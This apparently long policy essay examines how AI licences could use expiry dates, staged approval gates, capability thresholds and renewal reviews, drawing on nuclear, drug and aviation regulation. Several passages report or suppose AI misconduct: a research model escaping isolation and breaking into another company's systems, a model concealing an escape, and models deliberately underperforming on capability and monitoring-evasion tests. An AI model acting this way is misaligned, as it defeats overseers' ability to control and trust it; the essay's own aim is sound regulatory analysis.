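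The better assumption depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well where a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with drugs and building materials. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. A test before release can show whether a chatbot gives wrong answers in chemistry, but not whether ten years of chatbots will leave students less willing to learn chemistry. I expect overseers to learn little about the second kind of harm without widespread use. Learning by doing is a terrible plan for dealing with a loss of human control, because overseers might discover the danger only when the catastrophe happens.

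Gans's case for adopting a technology quickly is strongest when society can stop using it. Expiry dates and shutdown capacity make rapid adoption easier to defend, so a company that wants to move fast has a reason to support them.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both learning by doing and learning by waiting. It recommends an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a company may scale up its technology by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. It proves that no other policy does better in the worst case, whatever the company privately learns. A company that goes slower than the limit has its own reasons for caution, and in the model those reasons also serve the public.

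They also prove that, among policies that do this well, only the speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway. That matters for expiry dates, which lose their force if everyone expects the government to back down. But the proofs assume that a harmful technology also hurts the company, though less than it hurts everyone else, so they do not cover a company that profits from the harm.

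### How Congress chose forty years

Actual term lengths have little to do with this kind of reasoning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors for up to 40 years, a limit that Congress set in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Congress borrowed the scheme from the Communications Act of 1934, under which radio stations held licences for several years and could renew them as long as they kept to their charters. It chose 40 years because utilities typically paid off a power plant in that time through customers' bills. Congress did not base the limit on safety, technical or environmental factors, according to the NRC's *Additional Information on Orientation*.

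The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Renewal* also mentions antitrust concerns, presumably because a permanent licence would have helped its holder keep out competitors. Engineers may have designed some reactor parts to last 40 years because they expected the licence to run that long, which would have given the term a technical basis it lacked at the start. By January 2022 the NRC had renewed the licences of 94 reactors, for 20 years each.

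Cost recovery is a reasonable concern for a legislature, but it would lead to very different terms for AI. Developers now replace their best models within months, so a licence for a particular model needs to last only a year or two for its owner to earn back the training cost. Data centres take longer to pay off, but their owners can use them for other models or for non-AI work. If investors still need more certainty, the government could keep the term short and promise to repay part of the unrecovered cost when it refuses renewal through no fault of the holder. In the example of the $100 million plant, that would be up to $50 million after five years. The drawback is that every such refusal would cost taxpayers money.

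Terms can also grow when a law is renewed. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much nuclear companies must pay after an accident and sets up insurance to cover the claims. Congress gave it ten years, hoping that private insurers would by then have enough experience to take over. The insurers did not take over, and Congress extended the act twice, by ten years each time. Later extensions included 15 years in 1988, about 20 in 2005 and 40 in 2024, the last being about twice the 19-year generation after which Jefferson thought laws should expire. The act now runs to the end of 2065.

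The act's end date also affects only new reactors. If Congress lets the act lapse, reactors that already have licences keep their coverage. This protects people living near existing plants, who would otherwise lose their guarantee of compensation. It also weakens the deadline, because the owners of those plants lose little if the act lapses.

### How much AI changes during a term

A nuclear reactor near the end of its licence is much the same machine the regulator approved, but an AI licence of the same length would cover systems nobody had imagined when it began. Even a licence of only seven years, if granted at the end of 2019, would be expiring about now, and its drafters would have been thinking of GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs.

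METR, an independent group that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original data, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to a later update to the method (METR, 2026).

Progress has since sped up. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research.

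If that pace merely continued, without speeding up any more, the terms under discussion would cover this much change:

| Term | Equivalent years of progress at the 2024–25 pace | Growth in time horizon if it doubled every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 6 (range 4 to 9) | 35-fold |
| Seven years | 14 (range 9 to 21) | About 4,100-fold |
| Forty years | 80 (range 52 to 120) | 69 doublings |

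Even on the older, slower trend used in the last column, a model that could handle a one-hour task at the start of a three-year term could handle a 35-hour task by the end. After seven years, it could handle a task that takes a person about two working years. The forty-year row is arithmetic, not a forecast, and is included only to show that nobody should write a forty-year AI licence.

The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons of individual models are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every seven months, that is about eight months of progress, which hardly matters in choosing between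 a three-year and a seven-year term.

Equal multiples of task length are also not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. So the table is better at showing that systems will change a great deal than at showing what they will be able to do.

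### Expiry triggered by events

If the pace of change is uncertain, a drafter might prefer to end the permission when a specified event occurs instead of on a fixed date. The usual triggers are a system passing a capability threshold, a serious incident, and a major modification.

Whether a licence should expire on a fixed date or at a capability threshold depends partly on where the danger comes from. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes "state hazard", the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, from "step hazard", the danger of advancing to a stronger one. State hazard builds up month by month, so a calendar term suits it. Step hazard depends on how far the technology advances, not how long that takes. A two-year licence would allow one step in a slow period and five in a fast one, whereas a capability threshold would require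 the developer to seek renewal at every step.

Gan shows that under uncertainty, rules can fix the dates or cap the risk, but whichever they don't control will vary. Gan's example uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the chance of catastrophe is 75% if developers race at full speed. In the example, a regulator promises to keep the risk near 1% a month and, fearing that a rival will catch up, to delay development by no more than a year.

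Even if the developer devoted all its computing power to safety research, it would need at least 17 of the 30 months before the deadline to learn enough. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the deadline and the required level of safety. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a law that guarantees both a date and a level of safety may be impossible to fulfill.

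#### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety commitments, shows how hard such triggers are to apply. The company reaches the threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's study that the company had already crossed it, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

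Outsiders cannot easily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Even people who had seen all of that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. A licence that expired at such a threshold would probably lead to a court case, with the key documents under seal.

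Testing the models directly has its own problems. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks but had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. The eight-month uncertainty in time horizons is minor for a three-year term, but it could decide whether a particular model exceeds the threshold.

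Computing power, the proxy that the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 use, is at least easier to observe.

#### Modifications and incidents

Aviation engineers must get software tools qualified before using them to help certify aircraft, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the well-developed rule for when they must do so again. If nothing has changed, the qualification stands. If only the tool's surroundings have changed, it stands as long as the applicant shows that the new surroundings are equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must analyse the effects and requalify whatever the change affects. The applicant bears the burden of proof in all three cases.

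AI developers change their products so often that a licence ending at every change would be useless. The aviation rule avoids this because it depends on whether a change affects what the certificate relies on, however large or small the change looks. US medical regulators similarly have manufacturers list in advance which changes an AI product may undergo and which results would require another review. Under O'Keefe's proposal for government AI, Congress could write a similar list into each approval.

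Incidents are the easiest trigger to explain to voters, but also the easiest to get wrong, because they do nothing until some harm has happened and they give the licence holder a reason to hide problems. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day or so, while American regulators took three days. An automatic rule would have removed that delay. But nobody can conceal an airliner crash, whereas a developer might well be able to conceal that its model had briefly escaped its controls. It would be better if reporting an incident brought the next review forward and concealing one ended the licence.

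I think a licence should end on a fixed date or at a triggering event, whichever comes first. The fixed date is needed because overseers may miss the event or argue about it for years. It should probably be no more than two or three years away for frontier AI, and later for narrow systems that change slowly. For capability thresholds, the drafter should adopt aviation's burden of proof, so that a developer who cannot show that a model is below the threshold has to treat it as above. Because current tests are weak, this rule would send most new frontier models back to the regulator before release.

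## Dividing approval into stages

An approval gate controls whether a technology may enter its next stage, unlike an expiry date, which controls whether it may continue. The drafter has to specify the condition the project must meet, the evidence that counts, who judges that evidence, what the project may not do in the meantime, and what happens if the project fails. If the gate lacks either a judge or a consequence, it cannot be enforced. With house wiring, the condition is the electrical code, the evidence is what the inspector can see, and bad wiring has to come out.

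Gates suit harms that would occur before any review date. Their weakness is that people have usually spent a lot of money by the time they reach a late gate. The US Supreme Court split over this problem in 1961.

### The reactor near Detroit

In August 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, gave the Power Reactor Development Company a provisional permit to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie. The site was about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from that of Toledo. The reactor was a fast breeder, a type designed to make more fuel than it uses, and engineers had little experience with the design. Two months earlier the Commission's safety advisers had reported that they did not know enough to be sure the reactor could run safely there.

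The permit let the company build the reactor but not operate it. The company would need a second licence to operate it, and would have to show "reasonable assurance" that the finished plant would not endanger the public. Three labour unions objected. After long hearings the Commission kept the permit in force, finding that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at the site without undue risk. An appeals court set that order aside.

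In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7-2 for the Atomic Energy Commission. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion read the Atomic Energy Act as a step-by-step procedure in which a company gets a permit, builds, and then applies to operate. The Commission must make a definite finding of safety only at the last step. The opinion also held that the Commission needed no "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near a large city, and declined to assume that it would abuse its powers when deciding whether to license operation. It added that the company knew it was building at its own risk and might lose everything it spent.

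This procedure has a good engineering argument behind it. Nobody can fully establish the safety of a new design on paper, and some of the evidence comes from research done during construction of the plant.

Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*. He began with the Commission's admission that it had not "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant quantities of radioactive material. Douglas thought the Act required an answer before construction. Once millions had gone into the plant, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He attributed that momentum partly to the desire to salvage the investment and partly to embarrassment: "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

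The text of the Act gave him some support, because the default at the second stage favoured the applicant. The Act provided that once a company had finished a plant as its permit described, the Commission "shall" issue the operating licence unless someone showed good cause against it.

Congress had also foreseen the problem. Senator Hubert Humphrey had proposed an amendment to forbid construction permits until the whole licensing procedure was over, because a large investment "surely would have been prejudicial" to the later decision. He withdrew it when the senator in charge of the bill assured him that a permit and a licence "are the same thing". Seven years after the Act passed, the Court held that the two were different.

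The reactor, Fermi 1, started up at low power in 1963. On 5 October 1966 loose metal plates blocked the flow of its sodium coolant, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The operators shut it down, and no abnormal amount of radiation escaped. It restarted in 1970, and its owners decided in late 1972 to close it for good. The accident shows that the doubts about the design were reasonable, but it is weaker evidence for Douglas's prediction, because although the Commission did grant the operating licence, nobody can know whether it would have refused the same design on paper.

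### How spending changes the later decision

Douglas blamed human weakness, but even a detached official would become more lenient as money was spent. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and would produce benefits worth 120. Before construction, the project is worthwhile only if the expected harm is below 20. Once the plant is built, the 100 cannot be recovered, so running it is worthwhile as long as the expected harm is below 120.

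| Already spent | Still to spend | Largest expected harm at which going ahead still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 70 |
| 100 | 0 | 120 |

The tolerable harm rises sixfold even though nobody has acted in bad faith. The majority stressed that the company builds at its own risk. That doesn't change the calculation, because society loses the use of the plant no matter who paid for it, but it does give the company a reason not to start a project it expects to fail.

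A standard that ignores cost offers better protection. The Act required "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", so a plant that didn't provide it failed the test regardless of cost. This works as long as "adequate" has a definite meaning. Where officials have to judge what is adequate, cost can still influence their decision.

### Byron and Shoreham

Two later reactor cases help show whether the dissent was right. The first concerned Commonwealth Edison's Byron station in Illinois, which was expected to cost over $3 billion. In January 1984, when the station's first reactor was nearly finished, a licensing board refused it an operating licence because the board had no confidence in the company's checks on its contractors' work. The board belonged to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator, and no licensing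 board had refused an operating licence before.

The refusal lasted nine months. In May an appeal board sent the case back for more hearings, reasoning that a large reinspection programme might resolve the doubts. In October the licensing board accepted the results and approved the plant, which got its full-power licence in February 1985.

The board objected that nobody could vouch for the workmanship at Byron, and inspectors can go back and check welds and cables. An approval stage is working properly when a refusal sends a company away to produce missing evidence. Someone who agrees with Douglas can still say that the system found a way to approve Byron. The case would be a harder test if the board had found a design flaw that nobody could fix.

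The Shoreham plant on Long Island came closer to Douglas's fear. Its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, first estimated the cost at about $70 million but spent more than $5 billion. In 1983, with the plant mostly built, Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate the area safely in an accident. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county, and both refused to take part in the emergency planning that the NRC's rules required.

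The NRC responded in 1987 by changing its rules so that it could approve a company's own emergency plan when local governments would not cooperate. In April 1989 it granted a full-power licence. By then the company had agreed to hand the plant to New York State for one dollar, and Shoreham never ran commercially. Customers paid for most of the plant through their electricity bills. Low-power tests had made the reactor radioactive, which added well over $100 million to the cost of dismantling it.

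The agency that had allowed the plant to be built behaved much as Douglas expected. The refusal came from a county and a governor who had no vote on the licence but held a practical veto, because evacuating Long Island requires the police. The lesson for a drafter is to find out who holds such a veto and get their decision before construction, when a refusal costs a few million dollars in planning.

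### Settling safety before construction

In 1989 the NRC created an option close to what Douglas had wanted, and Congress confirmed it in 1992. A company can apply for a combined licence to build and operate a reactor, and the NRC settles the main safety questions before construction starts. The company must still pass a smaller check before loading fuel, by showing that the plant passes the inspections and tests listed in the licence, such as a test that a pump delivers a stated flow.

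The industry liked this arrangement because opponents could no longer reopen the main question when the plant was finished. They would have to show that the company had failed, or would fail, a listed test.

An early decision also misses what people learn later. The NRC approved the first combined licences for new reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in February 2012, eleven months after the Fukushima accident. The vote was four to one. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted no because the licences did not bind the company to make the safety changes that Fukushima might require. The NRC can still order changes to a licensed plant, but it has to start that process itself.

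A combined licence works when designers can say in advance what the finished product will be. This is roughly true of a standard reactor, but it was not true of Fermi 1 and is not true of a frontier AI model, whose developers discover its abilities largely by training it. For such technologies, the regulator must be able to refuse approval at the later stage, and the drafter must find other ways to limit the pressure to approve a project already under way. Giving the second decision to people who did not make the first can help, as can doing as much of the testing as possible before the expensive stage.

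### Accelerated drug approval

Drug regulation offers a second model, in which a product is approved early and the proof is completed afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily requires evidence that a drug helps patients live longer or feel better. Since 1992 it has also had a faster route for serious conditions, called accelerated approval. A company can rely on a substitute measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, but it must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

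Staged approval can let a drug onto the market before a larger trial finds that it doesn't work. This happened with Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women, in which it cut births before 37 weeks by about a third. The agency accepted this as a sign that babies would be healthier. The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women, and in March 2019 the company announced that the drug had not worked. About 11% of women gave birth before 35 weeks whether or not they received it, and the babies of those who did were no healthier.

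Makena then stayed on sale for four more years:

- In October 2019 outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal.
- In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre formally proposed it. The company asked for a hearing, as the law allowed.
- The hearing took place in October 2022, and the advisers voted 14 to 1 against the drug.
- The FDA withdrew approval on 6 April 2023, refusing the company's request for time to wind down sales.

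Makena was on the market for twelve years, the last four of them after it had failed its test. Much of the delay came from the default, which kept the drug on sale until the agency had won its case. Its maker therefore continued to earn revenue for as long as the proceedings lasted.

Early approval had also made the drug harder to test. American doctors had adopted it as standard care, and few of their patients would risk being given a placebo. The company therefore recruited mostly abroad, and less than a quarter of the women in the trial were American. It then argued that the result might not apply to American women. Gans's case for learning by using a technology assumes that use produces information, but here widespread use left few untreated patients to compare with the treated ones.

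Congress tightened the system in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, which reduces the recruitment problem. Companies must report on progress every 180 days. A faster withdrawal procedure replaces the old formal hearing with a written appeal and a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy. But Congress did not change the default, so a drug stays on sale unless someone acts to remove it.

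The European Union's early approvals, called conditional authorizations, last one year, and the company must apply to renew them. This shifts the burden of justifying continued approval onto the company, though less than one might hope. In September 2023 the EU's medicines agency recommended against renewing Translarna, a muscular dystrophy drug first authorized in 2014. The company contested the advice, and the authorization did not end until March 2025.

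For AI, the equivalent would be a limited release in which the developer must confirm that the system is safe in use. The study to confirm this should be running before the release begins, and it should include some comparable schools or hospitals that continue without the system.

### OpenAI's reviews

AI developers already run their own staged reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's staff, and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or hold back the release.

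The move from research to staff use gets less public attention than a product launch but may matter more. During research, OpenAI keeps a model in an isolated environment. Once staff start using it for real work, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and the systems it runs on. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing staff use, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves.

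Before public release, a model undergoes further tests, including some by outside parties if it is among the most capable, and reviewers take a second look at the warnings that monitoring raised during staff use. This second look is valuable because it adds new evidence. If each of two reviews catches half of all dangerous models and their errors are independent, together they catch 75%. If both rely on the same tests, they miss the same models, and the total could be as low as 50%.

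The comparison with reactors fails at the research stage because a model can act while its developers are still training and testing it, whereas a half-built reactor contains no fuel and cannot melt down. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model that had not passed any gate escaped its isolation during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the internet and built a central system for halting it.

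A gate for AI therefore has to come before or during training as well as after it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for models that reach its highest danger level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further by calling for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear companies have to produce. OpenAI describes that standard as a goal and concedes that new abilities emerging at each level make it hard to reach.

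Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee "sort of formally requested" a delay of models on two occasions. On many other occasions, it asked for more information before its final review.

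A delay costs a company much less than a refusal, so these cases resemble Byron more than Shoreham. Everyone with a vote in this procedure belongs to OpenAI or its foundation. Outside testers can report a problem, but the procedure gives them no power to stop a release. Douglas worried about an agency that had only approved an investment, whereas here the organization judging the release made the investment itself.

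### Limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers across the industry adopt common limits on how capable their models may become (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. A week later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* as a way to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people.

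Pachocki's main measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. If a model typically gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

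Altman and Brockman want developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal has three of the five parts of a gate, namely a rough condition, a suggested kind of evidence and a prohibition, but it lacks a judge and a consequence. Without a judge, each developer would decide for itself whether it had met the condition.

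OpenAI gives a fair reason for wanting common rules. It halted training of its most capable models for eleven days in September, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". A developer that withholds its own approval while its rivals proceed falls behind them, and its leaders know this when they judge the evidence.

#### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, published a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and released Anthropic's loss figures, but named three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

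Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes later. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

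Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. At almost no cost, a developer could change its training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as able. It might, for instance, use less ordinary web text and more worked problems, which would make the model worse at predicting web pages but no worse at solving problems. A reactor's owner has neither a comparable way nor a reason to make a pump look weaker on the test than it is in service.

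The limit could also do harm. Developers barred from better pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan works for a competitor, but others have found the same gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A cap set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models. Mowshowitz also notes that different developers' scores are hard to compare because they depend on how each developer splits text into pieces and what data it uses.

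Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much models improve without a drop in perplexity, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still rose at about half the frontier rate, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would be a large effect for one rule, but it would slow progress without stopping it.

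Computing power, the measure in the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938, looks no better. 凤凰网 also reports Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Both bills set their threshold at 10²⁶, so they would miss those models.

#### A better measure still needs a judge

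Kaplan would keep loss but add three other measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to game all four, although a capable model might deliberately do badly on tests of its overall ability and its ability to evade monitoring.

Kaplan also suggests combining these measures with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After training a new model that could advance the frontier, a developer would wait for a set period before using it to build stronger AI. The condition here is the passage of time, which is easier to verify than ability, provided developers cannot dispute when training ended. The waiting period would let people study the model before it helped design its successor. It would be most useful if someone outside the company could extend it when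 the study went badly.

The same outsiders could run the measurements. They could keep the test text secret, apply one method to every company's models, and inspect the training records for signs that a developer had worsened its score on purpose. Developers would have to show these inspectors some of their most valuable secrets, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest they would be reluctant. A law could overcome that reluctance by requiring developers to get the inspectors' approval before they start and pay for the next large training run.

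## Reviewing a licence when it comes up for renewal

As a licence nears its end date, someone has to examine the evidence and decide whether to give the holder another term. American nuclear regulators have been making this decision since 2000 and have almost always granted renewal. NRC's *Status of Initial License Renewal Applications and Industry Initiatives* lists renewed licences for 98 reactors as of January 2026, two applications that the owners withdrew, and no refusals. How much can be learned from that record depends on what the reviewers examine.

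### How the NRC reviews a reactor

The owner of a reactor may apply for renewal up to 20 years before the licence ends. The NRC allows this partly so that a company has time to replace the plant if its application fails. In *Filing a Renewed License Application*, its reply to a petition to halve the 20 years, the agency estimated that building a new power station takes 10 to 14 years.

In 2007 a company typically spent two years and $20 million preparing a renewal application, and the NRC spent 22 months and $4 million reviewing it. NRC staff check the owner's plans for managing the plant's ageing, partly at headquarters and partly at the plant. Regional inspectors then visit to see whether the plans work. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, then reads the staff's reports and advises the commissioners.

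In the safety review, staff look only at parts that have no moving pieces and are not replaced on a schedule, such as the reactor vessel, the main pipes and the casings of pumps. They leave out motors, diesel generators, batteries and switches, because routine maintenance should show when those wear out. They also take as given the plant's "current licensing basis", the set of rules and written commitments that already apply to it. The review therefore does not cover security, evacuation planning or whether a reactor belongs on that site.

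A separate environmental review uses one generic study for effects that most plants share, and staff examine other effects plant by plant. A federal appeals court upheld this approach in July 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*). The legal test is lenient, since the NRC refuses renewal on environmental grounds only if the damage would be so great that leaving energy planners the option of running the plant would be unreasonable.

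Neighbours, states and campaign groups can ask for a hearing, but only on matters within the scope of the review. To renew the licence, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance" that the owner will manage the effects of ageing. The owner can meet this test partly with promises. If the finding depends on a promise, the NRC makes that promise a condition of the licence, and inspectors generally check it just before the extra years begin.

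A coalition of environmental groups filed the 2010 petition, objecting that little can be learned from a plant's first 20 years about how it will age. Many machines fail frequently when new, seldom in middle age and frequently again near the end, so a plant that applies early does so when its failure rate is lowest. The NRC replied that 20 years of operation provide substantial information, that good maintenance prevents the late rise in failures, and that nobody had shown the pattern exists at nuclear plants.

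The groups also argued that an early decision denies a hearing to people who move to the area later. The NRC answered that current residents represent these newcomers well enough, and that newcomers can petition to have the licence changed, suspended or revoked. Because they have to persuade the agency to act, that remedy resembles the power of repeal, which Jefferson thought "not an equivalent" to an expiry date.

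### Indian Point and timely renewal

Indian Point's two working reactors stood on the Hudson River, less than 40 miles from midtown Manhattan. Unit 2's licence ran to September 2013 and Unit 3's to December 2015. Entergy, which owned the reactors, applied to renew both licences in April 2007.

Under the federal rule of timely renewal, an old licence stays in force while the agency considers a renewal application that the holder filed on time. For reactors, this means filing at least five years before the licence expires. Without the rule, an agency could close a lawful business by working slowly. Entergy had filed more than six years ahead, so both reactors kept running.

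The NRC had projected that a review with a hearing would take 30 months, though no renewal had yet gone through a hearing. Indian Point's review took more than 11 years. New York State and environmental groups raised many objections, and a licensing board held hearings in 2012 and 2015. The Town of Cortlandt (2008), whose 27,000 residents lived around the plant, complained that NRC staff had opposed every petition to intervene over the safety of the ageing reactors. Staff regarded those matters as part of everyday oversight.

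New York could also apply pressure because the plant needed state approval for its use of river water, which the state refused in 2010. In January 2017 Entergy agreed to close both reactors by 2021, citing low electricity prices, and the state dropped its objections. The NRC issued the renewed licences in September 2018, when Unit 2 had run for almost five years past its original end date and Unit 3 for almost three. Unit 2 closed in April 2020 and Unit 3 in April 2021. As at Shoreham, the state government had no vote on the licence but in effect refused it.

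An expiring licence normally lapses unless the regulator renews it. Under timely renewal, a holder who applies on time can keep using the technology until the regulator decides, and so loses little from a slow review.

Regulators can waive even the filing deadline. Pacific Gas and Electric withdrew its renewal application for California's Diablo Canyon plant in 2018, when it planned to close the reactors at the end of their licences. The state later decided that it needed the electricity. In March 2023 the NRC exempted the company from the five-year filing deadline, and the company applied again that November, a year before the first licence was due to end. The application was still under review in January 2026, after both original end dates had passed.

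The rule would weaken a short licence more than a long one. A five-year overrun like Unit 2's lengthens a 40-year term by an eighth, but would make a two-year AI licence last seven years. The drafter could let existing services continue for six months after the end date while barring the holder from releasing new models. The holder would then want a quick decision, and the six-month limit would give the regulator a deadline.

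### Renewals to 80 years

Since 2019 the NRC has also granted second renewals, which extend a reactor's licensed life from 60 years to 80. The Department of Energy's *THE 80 CLUB* (2026) counts 25 reactors at 13 plants with these licences as of June 2026. Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses After 16 Won Approval* (2026) gives the same total in late November.

| | First renewal (to 60 years) | Second renewal (to 80 years) |
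|---|---|---|
| Reactors approved | 98 | 25 |
| Reactors refused | 0 | 0 |
| Applications withdrawn | 2, covering 3 reactors | None listed |

The NRC has, however, withdrawn second renewals it had already granted. In February 2022 the commissioners ruled that the 2013 generic environmental study did not cover operation beyond 60 years, according to the NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications*. The Commission had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier, but its membership had since changed. The ruling delayed several pending applications and affected two plants that already had their second renewals, Turkey Point in Florida and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The commissioners moved the end dates of those licences back to the 60-year mark until staff had done a proper review. The agency issued a new generic study in August 2024, and both plants have since regained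 their 80-year licences.

The commissioners could be strict because their ruling did not stop any reactors. The extra years at Turkey Point would not begin until 2032. If they had discovered the same error in 2033, correcting it would have meant shutting down a working plant, and they might well have found a reason to let it run. Early review relies on older evidence, but it leaves time to correct mistakes before the extra years begin, an advantage that the 2010 petition overlooked.

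#### Faster reviews

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to finish renewal reviews within 12 months instead of 18. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC renews Hatch nuclear license in under a year* (2026) reports that the Robinson plant in South Carolina was the first renewed under the new limit, in April 2026, and that Georgia's Hatch plant followed in June. The agency appears to count the 12 months from the day it accepts an application as complete. It accepted Hatch's on 13 June 2025 and announced the renewal on 12 June 2026, nearly 13 months after the application arrived.

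Some of the time saved came from reducing duplication. Staff now match the depth of each review to the risk and reuse the results of earlier reviews. Since August 2025 they have also used AI to streamline the written safety evaluation, according to the NRC's *License Renewal Progress*.

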